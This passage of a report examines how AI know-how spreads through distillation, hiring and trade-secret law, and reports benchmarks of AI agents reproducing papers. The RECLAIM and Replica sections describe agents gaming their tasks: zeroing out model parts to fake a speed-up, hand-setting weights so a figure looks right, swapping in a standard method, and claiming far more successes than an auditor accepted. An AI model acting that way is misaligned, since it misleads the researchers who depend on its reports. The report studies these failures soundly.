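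The weights allowed other groups to use R1 at once and to train their own models on its outputs. For a team that wanted a good small model, those outputs were more useful than R1's method. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning, and the one based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME. Reinforcement learning on the same model had reached 47% with DeepSeek's own recipe and 50% with Yu's improved one.

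But distillation requires a stronger model to copy. None of the six distilled models scored as high as R1 on AIME, and DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The open reproductions did not show that outsiders could go beyond those models. Their best AIME score was 50%, against R1's 79.8%, and they started from a model that Alibaba had already pre-trained.

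## Hiring from rivals: Meta's recruits of 2025 and Google's departures of 2026

DeepSeek built R1 with a largely home-trained staff, but other companies have tried to gain know-how by hiring from rivals. Meta recruited dozens of researchers from rival laboratories in the summer of 2025, and several well-known researchers left Google a year later. If researchers carry much of what a laboratory knows, then once each company had had time to train new models, Meta's should have gained on its rivals' and Google's should have lost ground.

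These hires and departures are rough experiments at best, because both companies were also spending record sums on computing and every laboratory could read the same papers. Researchers also don't leave at random, and some go because their employer is already falling behind.

### Meta before the hiring

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and held back a much larger one. It entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena (now Arena), a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. That version came second, while the one Meta released to the public came 32nd. Neither Scout nor Maverick was a reasoning model, although OpenAI had announced one, o1, almost seven months earlier.

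Meta had been losing people too. In May 2025 Business Insider found that only 3 of the 14 people named on the first Llama paper, from February 2023, were still at Meta. Those departures may have hurt Llama 4, but they can't be the whole explanation. Several of the 14 had left by mid-2023, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, still scored close to the best closed models of the time.

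### The recruits and their pay

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo at the end of the month, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven researchers and engineers who were joining. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice startup.

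Some of Meta's recruits knew things that outsiders had spent months trying to work out. Trapit Bansal had helped start OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning for chains of thought, the method that OpenAI withheld when it announced o1. Shengjia Zhao had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and became the new unit's chief scientist in July. Jack Rae had led DeepMind's work on Gopher and later worked on Google's Gemini models.

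Meta reportedly offered recruits very high pay, though the figures are disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, replied that the three had received no such bonus. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's language model team, and the New York Times reported about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher.

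Meta could have had good reason to pay such sums even to researchers who brought no secrets from a rival. Its capital spending, mostly on data centres and the machines in them, was $72 billion in 2025. A quarter of $250 million is less than a thousandth of that. If one researcher's judgment saved Meta from wasting 1% of its machines for a year, the savings would have been many times the salary. A company also gains when a competitor loses a good researcher.

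Two of Meta's recruits had returned to OpenAI by late August 2025, after less than a month at Meta, according to WIRED. People can pass on know-how even during a short stay, as the Glasgow physicists found when a Russian colleague visited, so counting who stayed wouldn't measure what Meta learned.

### From Llama 4 to Muse

The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Meta followed it with Muse Wonder in October. The two independent measures here are Arena and the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score and is produced by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

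| Date | Meta's model | Measure | Result | Best model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Arena | 32nd | – |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Intelligence Index | 52 | 57 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | Arena | 3rd (1511) | 1526 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | Intelligence Index | 44 | 65 |

The Arena figures for November come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the weekly ranking. The report cautions that Arena measures users' preferences rather than models' abilities, and that models a few points apart are effectively tied.

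Scores on the Intelligence Index are comparable only within one version, because Artificial Analysis keeps making the tests harder. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in April but 30 on the version in use by late September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Meta's models improved greatly in a year, from Llama 4 Maverick's 18 to Muse Spark's 52 on the same earlier version. Muse Wonder's 44 is on the later version, so it doesn't mean that Meta's models got worse. Meta was still well behind the leader on that version.

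The results also vary by task. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Muse Wonder ahead of Google's best model, 1659 to 1609, on a test of long office assignments.

One piece of evidence for how much of the improvement came from the recruits is Meta's claim, when it released Muse Spark, that its new training recipe could reach Llama 4 Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the computing. That points to know-how, since a bigger data centre would have let Meta use more computing but would not have reduced the amount needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a saving of nearly threefold per year. Meta claimed more than three times that. But the figure is the company's own, and it would overstate the progress if Maverick was unusually inefficient.

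Meta had at least three sources of know-how besides its recruits. Its capital spending nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, which paid for more experiments as well as larger runs. The R1 paper and its reproductions had made a working recipe for reasoning models public months before the new unit started work. Llama 4 had lacked reasoning altogether, so any competent team could have achieved a good part of the improvement over it by using that recipe. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was also training on the outputs of open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

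Nobody has reported that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, hired on anything like Meta's scale. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 1678 on the office test, slightly above Muse Wonder, although it came only 24th on Arena, with 1485. A laboratory could evidently reach about Meta's level on some tasks without Meta's recruits. Those recruits probably saved Meta time, perhaps a good deal of it, but the public scores don't show how much.

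### Mistral's five months

The know-how that people bring with them is easier to isolate at a new company, which starts with no code, data or computers of its own. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked on Chinchilla, and the other two on the first Llama. Investors put in €105 million when the company was a few weeks old and had no product.

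Mistral released its first model on 27 September 2023, five months after the company was founded. The company said it had taken three months of intense work to assemble the team, rebuild the training software, and design a data preparation system from scratch. The model had about 7 billion weights, and on every test Mistral reported, it beat the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta had released that July.

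Mistral's founders had done the same job very recently, which must have helped, because they knew which experiments they could skip. They had to rebuild the data preparation, which was also where the Llama papers were vaguest. But much of the rest was public. Meta had described Llama's design in a paper and released code for running it, and Mistral's model kept most of that design.

MosaicML, an American startup, managed something similar without Llama's authors. In May 2023, about ten weeks after Llama came out, it released a model with 7 billion weights that it said matched the first Llama of that size. The final training run took nine and a half days and cost about $200,000. MosaicML was older than Mistral and had built its own training software, so the two aren't perfectly comparable. Still, Mistral's founders seem to have added the ability to surpass Llama quickly with a new team.

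A small model is also an easy test, because a failed run with 7 billion weights wastes days rather than months. Few of the hardware problems in Meta's OPT-175B logbook would have come up at that size.

### Google's departures and Gemini 4

Google's losses came in two bursts, and its new models followed soon afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Gemini, announces his move to OpenAI |
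| 19 June | Reports that John Jumper is leaving for Anthropic |
| 25 June | Reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel will follow Jumper |
| 5 August | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le leave to start a company |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon ties with OpenAI's best model on the Intelligence Index |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place |

Shazeer had joined Google in 2000 and played a key role in several of the methods behind large language models, according to Moyo's *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026). He had left once before, to start the chatbot company Character.AI, and his second stint at Google lasted less than two years. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal intended partly to bring him back, according to IT之家's *谷歌再失AI人才，两名Gemini核心骨干转投Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

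Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Adler's and Pritzel's work was closer to this report's cases. Adler had worked on coding systems and Pritzel on pre-training, according to McCann (2026) in *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push*.

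The August group went to Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor and will supply computing. Google therefore kept closer ties with those four than with the people who went to rivals. On the same day, Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day but stayed with Alphabet as its chief scientist.

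Carbon took first place a little over four months after Shazeer's announcement. Those dates alone don't show that Google could lose its most famous researchers without harm.

But Google had begun Gemini 4 before most of them left. Hassabis mentioned it by name in his note to staff on 5 August, when he praised the progress on new models. Shazeer had been one of Gemini's leaders until June, so whatever he contributed to the design probably stayed in it. Carbon's score mostly reflects what Google's staff knew before the departures. It doesn't show whether Google will make good decisions without the people who left about a successor, which will take longer than four months to appear.

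The departures can't easily explain Google's earlier trouble either. Nolan reported in August that the previous flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was already months behind a launch planned for June. Shazeer and the others were still at Google while it was working towards that launch. Argon was Google's first model above the cheaper Flash class in more than seven months, so the company seems to have released no such model between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4. The delay may have encouraged people to leave.

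Money probably helped as well. Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC article quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending was $51 billion in the third quarter. The same article says developers found Carbon two to four times slower than Argon at producing text. That would fit a larger model or one that does more computing per answer, but Google hasn't said which.

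Carbon's lead was also narrow. It scored 59, one or two points ahead of its nearest rivals, and had the best result on four of the index's nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was better as a coding agent. Carbon also gave false answers more often than Argon, with a hallucination rate of 11% against 4%. By the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher overall score than Carbon, at 65.

That doesn't show that the people who left for Anthropic took Google's advantage with them. *More than half of the 39 people who left Google for Anthropic* (2026), a tally on the website Keenable, still listed Jumper, Adler and Pritzel in early September as having announced a move but not started. The page looks machine-compiled, so it is weak evidence, but if it's right, they had little time to affect a model that came out in the autumn. The other 36 had started. Nine of the 39 worked in areas such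 as sales, energy and chips.

### Who gains and loses researchers

The moves of famous researchers are a poor guide to overall hiring and departures. Fortune (2026) published some figures from Zeki, a data company that tracks research and advanced engineering staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only two for each departure. Zeki's 2025 ratios were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

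DeepMind was therefore still growing while newspapers wrote about an exodus. Of those who left in the past twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of such hires in its home region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*.

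Anthropic had the best ratio and some of the best models, but it's hard to say which caused which. Researchers like to work where the models are good. They also like shares that are about to become valuable, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public when they hired from Google. Some researchers moved for the kind of work on offer. Fortune (2026) described a feeling in June that DeepMind gave science a lower priority than it had before ChatGPT, and linked Jumper's hiring to Anthropic's plans in biology.

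### Firms that hire the students of leading scientists

*Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers many more people than these two waves. The researchers identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists across ten subfields, whom they call "immortals". These were roughly the top 0.2% by h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has. The researchers then used dissertation records, laboratory web pages and LinkedIn to find about 22,000 of the scientists' former graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States, and matched them to the companies that employed them.

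The researchers estimated an equation for American companies listed on the stock market:

log(*Y*) = α · log(*K*) + γ · log(*L*) + δ · log(*T*) + other terms

where *Y* is the value the company adds to what it buys in, *K* its capital, *L* its number of employees, and *T* the number of these former students it has hired so far. The other terms allow for research spending, for lasting differences between companies, and for good and bad years. The number of interest is δ, which relates hiring to output from the same capital and staff.

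Baviskar and colleagues say in their abstract that companies which hire these people become 8% to 13% more productive. In the body of the paper, they estimate δ at between 0.062 and 0.13, and conclude that doubling the number of such hires raises output by 6.2% to 13%. The increase should be slightly smaller, 4.4% to 9.4%, because with logarithms on both sides, doubling *T* multiplies output by 2 to the power δ. On these estimates, a company that went from 10 of these people to 20 would produce that much more with the same machines and workforce.

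Two other statements in the paper fit poorly with its tables. According to the abstract, the effect gets stronger over time, but for information companies δ is 0.086 for the current number of hires, 0.072 for the number a year earlier and 0.062 for the number two years earlier. The effect is also supposed to be particularly large in information services, according to the text, but the figure for manufacturing is higher, at 0.130.

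The main difficulty is establishing cause and effect. Companies that hire these people were already larger, older and more profitable than the average listed company, and spent more on research. δ falls from 0.279 to 0.102 when the researchers allow for capital, staff and research spending. These measured differences therefore account for more than half of the simple association, and the researchers can't rule out that unmeasured differences explain some of the rest. A company with a good chief executive might hire AI experts, buy better computers and reorganise its warehouses in the same few years, or it might hire because it expects to grow.

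Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge all this and call their results disciplined evidence rather than definitive causal claims. They compared companies before and after an event, which can help separate cause from effect, but the event was a company's first AI patent, not its first hire. They also cite Babina and colleagues, who linked AI hiring to higher output and more patents but found no significant effect on productivity.

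The study has limited bearing on hiring from rivals because it follows people who learned their skills at universities and leaves out private companies, which until recently included almost every new AI laboratory. If its estimates are roughly right, they suggest that trained people bring something useful to ordinary companies. That could be tacit knowledge or just the ability to understand the latest papers.

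### What a leaver may take

The law in both America and Britain lets departing employees use their general skill and experience anywhere, but trade secrets belong to the employer. American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

The division follows the types of know-how fairly closely. Skill at reading a training log belongs to the employee. The mix of data used to train an unreleased model, a withheld detail, is a good example of a trade secret. Knowledge that an approach failed can also be one if it was expensive to discover. DeepSeek published its failures with tree search, but a researcher who had seen a similar failure inside OpenAI would have had to keep it secret. In practice, it is hard to see how anyone could make researchers forget such a failure, and they can steer a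 new team away from the approach without saying why.

California, where most American laboratories are, makes it especially easy to change employers. State law voids almost any contract that stops people from working in their profession, including clauses that bar them from joining a competitor. Since 2024 this has applied even to contracts signed outside California. California courts have also rejected the argument that a person should be kept out of a job because they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can restrict what a new employee works on, but needs evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not just that they know them.

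British courts may enforce a ban on joining a competitor if the ban protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. An employer can also keep someone on the payroll through a long notice period without giving them any work. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, so a year's wait could make much of a researcher's detailed knowledge out of date, though their judgment would lose less of its value.

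In the English case *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a sales manager left to start a rival business, and his former employer claimed he was using its information about customers, routes and prices. The company lost. The courts distinguished trade secrets, which a former employee can't use even from memory, from confidential information that becomes part of an employee's own skill, which they may use after leaving. A learning rate that a researcher remembers could belong to either category.

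### The cases so far

In the clearest criminal case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand files between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a notes program on his laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him escape detection at first. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese startup and founding another.

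In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had built a working system from the documents, so the trial couldn't settle whether the documents would have been enough to build one.

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought two civil cases. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to his own devices. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI during the case. The allegations are still unproven.

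In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. Some of the allegations concerned copied source code, and another concerned an executive who knew how xAI built data centres so quickly. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI told them to take anything or used what they took.

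Hiring a rival's staff is therefore legal in itself, even when the new employer plainly wants what they know. The cases that have got furthest depend on copied files, probably because copying leaves traces on a computer. Remembering which of two methods failed leaves no trace, so court cases are very limited evidence of how often such knowledge moves.

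## AI agents given a published paper and told to reproduce it

An AI agent has never worked for a rival laboratory, and it can't call a paper's authors or visit them. Giving it a paper and some computing time therefore tests how much know-how the written record carries, though the agent can fill gaps with its own experiments. Unlike an ordinary newcomer, the agent relies on a model trained on an enormous amount of public code and text, so it has probably seen how most people in a subfield prepare their data and choose their settings.

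### From running code to writing it

The easiest version of the task is to run code that already works. In 2024, researchers at Princeton published CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) based on 90 papers with public code. Agents had to install the code, run it and answer questions about the results. The best agent at the time solved 21% of the hardest tasks. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark, so its scores no longer reveal much about which agent is better. CORE-Bench also includes only papers whose code reproduced the results, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can handle the code researchers typically release.

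PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, required agents to rebuild 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without the authors' code. With the authors' help, OpenAI divided each paper into a tree of small requirements, such as whether the program includes a certain step or whether a result matches. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets, so a partial reproduction earns some credit. The best agent scored 21%, while people who had machine learning doctorates or were studying for them scored 41% after 48 hours of work. The human figure comes from the best of three attempts on only three of the papers. OpenAI's o1 scored about 27% on those three, so the gap on the same papers was about 14 percentage points rather than 20.

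Scores have risen since then, but not dramatically. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.5, and 34% for the paper's own system, AiScientist, with the open model GLM-5. A newer model did the grading, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 have since come out.

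GLM-5 scored higher in AiScientist than in a simpler agent, where it reached only 23%. AiScientist divides the work among several specialised agents, which keep their plans, experiment records and diagnoses of failures in shared files. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files, the score fell by 6.4 points. Published papers and code rarely include such a record of failed attempts, which evidently helped these agents.

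### RECLAIM's hundred papers

Salunkhe's team at the University of Illinois built RECLAIM to measure how an agent's success depends on what authors release. The benchmark has 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For 34, the authors released code, data and trained weights. Another 33 came without weights, so the agent had to train the model itself. The last 33 came without code, so the agent had to write the program from the paper's description, using public data.

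For each paper, the researchers chose one number before any agent started, usually from the experiment that supports the paper's main claim with the least compute. In most cases the agent had to come within the margin stated in the paper, or within 5% if there was none. In others it had to beat an older method or pass a threshold. The agent received the paper, links to the released artifacts, the target number, and a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours (hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI developers use). It had to work out for itself which settings would produce the number.

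Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs. It treated the agent's report as unproven and traced each number back to the command that produced it. Human graders also scored every run that started, without seeing the model's grades, and mostly agreed with it about which runs succeeded.

Each of four agents tried each paper once:

| Agent | Code, data and weights | No weights | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
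| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% |

Every agent did worst without code. Trained weights seem to have mattered much less. Only DeepSeek's agent did better with them, and with so few papers in each group, the 14-point difference could be chance. Weights also gave the agents more files to confuse. The agents measured the wrong model or dataset in 18 of the 136 runs where the authors had released everything, and in 9 of the 132 runs without weights.

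RECLAIM has almost equal numbers of the three kinds of paper, but NeurIPS does not. Of the conference papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, 33% came with everything, 44% lacked weights and 13% lacked code. The remaining tenth reported no experiments or depended on something outsiders couldn't get. Weighting DeepSeek's results by these shares gives

(0.33 × 41% + 0.44 × 27% + 0.13 × 12%) / 0.90 ≈ 30%

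This is a rough estimate. The researchers did not pick papers at random within each group, and they left out any that needed more than 96 H100-hours or a paid AI service.

The four agents were also not the strongest available in September 2026. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and gave each model only a simple set of tools. A better agent would probably reproduce more than 30%, but nobody has run one on these papers.

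Complete reproductions still seem uncommon with stronger agents. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of leading agents on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned 59% of the available credit but fully completed only 13 tasks. The tasks come from several sciences, so the figures don't apply directly to machine learning.

The other project was a 19-day public challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents on 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. The organisers' instructions, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told the agents to identify a paper's claims, try to reproduce them and keep a log. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) were reproduced in full. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.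 Many other attempts were inconclusive because artifacts were missing or the test was too small, so 12% underestimates what the agents could have done with more time.

People's attempts to reproduce papers are a useful comparison, although nobody has attempted RECLAIM's papers by hand. People also often fail to repeat a result with the original code, and Gundersen's team did worse without it, as the agents did. But Gundersen's team accepted partial results, which RECLAIM's auditor would not have counted. Raff reproduced most of his 255 papers without the original code, but some took him months.

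### Why the runs failed

After the grading, a language model read the record of each run and gave it one label for the main thing that happened:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the right experiment and missed the target | 76 |
| It reproduced the result | 72 |
| It wrote its own version and never checked it against the paper | 63 |
| It ran a different experiment | 46 |
| It measured the wrong model or dataset | 38 |
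| It stopped before producing a number | 31 |
| It got stuck installing software | 24 |
| It never started the experiment | 13 |
| It reported a number from the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The auditor accepted one more reproduction, which appears here under a different label, so the official total is 73.

The most common mistake was to skip the basic step of checking the baseline score against the paper's. The baseline is a simpler method that a paper usually compares with its own, giving scores for both. If an agent's baseline score differs from the published one, something in the set-up is wrong. On one paper, MiniMax's agent got 54% for a baseline with a published score of 61%. The agent noted the gap but added the new method to its faulty version anyway, and finished with 41% against a target of 66%.

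Agents also gave up early. The failed runs used 29% of their budget on average. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, the four agents together used 6% of their time and succeeded once in 48 runs. MiniMax's agent scored 39% on a set of arithmetic problems where the paper reported about 46%. It had noticed that the authors' file contained 200 test problems instead of the 300 in the paper. A run on the full set would have taken about 2 of its remaining 31 hours, but the agent decided against it and reported the 39%.

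That report was honest. In another run, the agent had to reproduce a speed-up that came from replacing parts of a language model with a calculation that needs less computation. When the faithful version was too slow, the agent made those parts return zeros, which needs even less, and the auditor disqualified the run. Agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the auditor accepted only 73. DeepSeek's agent instead claimed fewer successes (19) than the auditor found (27).

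The 76 runs that used the right experiment but missed the target are harder to interpret. The agent may have made a small error, had an unlucky random seed or used different hardware. The published number might also be one that nobody else could obtain.

Some of the successes required more than following instructions. One paper proposed a change to a layer of a language model, which a variable in the released code was supposed to switch on. The program converted the variable's value to lower case but compared it with a name in capitals, so the two never matched. Anyone who used the authors' script would have trained a model without the change. DeepSeek's agent found the fault by comparing the code with an older copy in the paper's supplement, fixed it and reproduced the result within the permitted margin.

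Muse Spark found a similar fault. The paper gave a parameter called gamma as 0.9, but the training script never passed it on, so the program used 0.5 without warning. After the fix, five runs averaged 98.90, compared with the published 98.89, although it's unclear how much gamma had mattered. For seven of RECLAIM's papers, a released file gives a different setting from the paper. Agents that read both the paper and the code can sometimes catch mistakes that people relying on only one would miss.

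### The same method with more or less explanation

Some of DeepSeek's fall from 41% to 12% may be due to the amount of compute the papers needed rather than the lack of released code. By the researchers' estimates, the papers without code needed an average of 19 H100-hours each, compared with 4 for the papers that came with everything. All four agents scored lower on papers that needed more compute.

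The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, which Zhao, Magka and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing how much the agent is told about it. The benchmark draws on a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Each record-holder's code is public. In each of 19 tasks, the agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the next one. Its score is the share of the improvement it recovers:

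(starting time − agent's time) / (starting time − next record's time)

If the first record took 10 minutes and the next took 8, an agent that gets down to 9 minutes scores 50%.

Agents got either no hint or a hint in the form of pseudo-code, a written description, or a short mock research paper. Without a hint, they recovered at most about a fifth of the improvement, while the best agent recovered a little under half with the fullest hints. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison is still informative because the fullest hints more than doubled the score on the same tasks.

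Agents given a good explanation also recovered less than half of the improvement. They already had working code for everything except the change itself, so a secret setting elsewhere in the program can't explain the shortfall. They had trouble turning a description into a fast, correct program, which takes engineering skill.

### Looking for the missing details elsewhere

PaperRepro, the system Li and colleagues describe in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, looks outside the target paper for details it leaves out. It starts with cited papers that have public code. If the researchers prepared their data in the same way as an earlier paper and didn't mention it, that paper's code may contain the step. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers by how relevant their code is, and the system keeps the best. It then divides the target method into components and decides whether to reuse each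 one from a cited paper's code, adapt it or write it afresh. On recommendation and time-series papers, more than 70% of the first version of the code came from other people's programs.

The system then runs its program, reads the error messages, training log and score, and fixes the code. It repeats this until its score is close enough or it runs out of attempts.

Finally, PaperRepro looks for practices that similar papers share. Before the test, it had worked through 191 other papers, sorted into groups with similar methods. A language model listed what the working programs in each group had in common. It kept a lesson only if it appeared in at least half of the group and improved results on a separate set of papers. Early lessons included keeping all the data on the same chip. Later ones included ways to normalise and sample the data, and preferring simpler designs.

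Li's team tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between the scores of PaperRepro's program and the authors' own code, as a percentage of the higher score. If the authors' code scores 0.80 and PaperRepro's program scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run counts as a 100% gap. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system, which used the same underlying model.

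To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed one at a time:

| Version | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without analysing the cited papers' code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without lessons from similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the most relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without feedback from running the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

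Feedback from running the program mattered most. This fits the earlier cases, where teams learned a lot from their own failed runs, but some of the effect must come from ordinary bugs, since a program that crashes counts as a complete failure. Analysing cited code mattered least of the four. Poorly chosen papers seem to do harm, because the system did worse without the selection step than without analysing cited code at all. But the selection step also determines the groups of similar papers, so removing it damages two parts of the system.

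RECLAIM's usual standard for a reproduction is a gap of 5%, so a gap of 10% falls short. PaperRepro's average gap was below 5% on three of the ten types of task. It also compares its score with the paper's while it makes repairs, so it could be adjusting a wrong method until it gave the right number. Three experts per task read the code to check for this, and gave PaperRepro an average of 8.5 out of 10 for how well it followed the paper, its settings and its completeness, compared with 6.2 for the best earlier system.

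Li and colleagues present all of this as the recovery of tacit knowledge, but their definition almost guarantees that conclusion. They call a decision tacit if the agent can't make it from the paper alone but can with the help of other code, test runs and similar papers. This excludes any skill that nobody could recover from those sources. By the stricter definition, PaperRepro recovers unstated details rather than tacit knowledge, because everything it recovers ends up as code or written notes, and the notes helped other models that had not taken part in the practice.

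### Training a model on reproduction

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model by having it practise replicating papers. Their company, Inherent, built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks based on 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one figure of results blacked out, and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to run the experiment and draw the figure. If the original experiment is too big, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim.

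Falck's team built Faraday from Qwen3.6-27B, one of the weaker models in RECLAIM. Faraday directs Codex, which writes the code using the much larger GPT-5.5. A judge, also built on GPT-5.5, examines the original figure and the agent's program, then scores how well the new figure matches, whether the experiment tests the claim, whether the agent used its time well and whether it behaved honestly. The team trained Faraday on these scores with a version of GRPO, using 242 tasks from machine learning papers.

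Before this training, Qwen scored lowest of the agents compared, even with help from Codex. Afterwards, Faraday scored highest. On 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, which it had not seen in training, Faraday scored on average 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. It beat both on 60% of these tasks and on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on the latter.

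The individual runs suggest what Faraday had learned. In one task, a network had to learn to produce precisely timed signals, and training failed at first. Codex tried to set the network's weights by hand so that the figure would look right. Faraday stopped Codex and found a way to train the network properly.

These results depend heavily on the judge. Faraday was trained entirely on points from a judge, so it may have learned what that judge rewards as well as how to do good research. On a set of tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge's rankings matched people's only weakly, with a correlation of 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between two people ranking the same attempts was not much higher, at 0.30. For another comparison, Falck and colleagues selected 41 cases in which the judge already gave Faraday a large lead. People preferred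 Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them, but because of that selection, this doesn't show that people would prefer it in general.

The researchers also tried to get the same improvement with written advice. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read Codex's earlier attempts and the judge's comments, and rewrote Codex's instructions. The final instructions correctly described what Codex had been doing wrong, but its scores hardly changed.

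### How much of the missing know-how was tacit?

In 13 of RECLAIM's 132 runs on papers without code, an agent rebuilt the method without help from its authors, so the know-how it needed can't have depended on meeting them. This supports the idea that much supposedly tacit knowledge is only unstated, at least for those papers.

The other 119 runs are poor evidence for the opposite view. In 62 of them, the agent's main mistake was running the wrong experiment or not checking its own version. One agent ignored a seven-point error in a baseline even though it had the correct number, and an email from the authors would not have helped it.

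In one run, though, a short message to an author might have helped. The paper proposed a new rule for adjusting a network's weights but came without code. Muse Spark programmed the rule and got 12% accuracy on a task where guessing gets 10%. Its version multiplied by the learning rate twice, which may have made the adjustments far too small. Either the paper's notation was misleading or the agent misread it, and an author could probably have said which in a sentence. Instead, the agent switched to a standard rule, scored 89% against a target of 79%, and reported a success. The auditor disqualified the run because the paper's whole argument was that its rule should replace the standard one.

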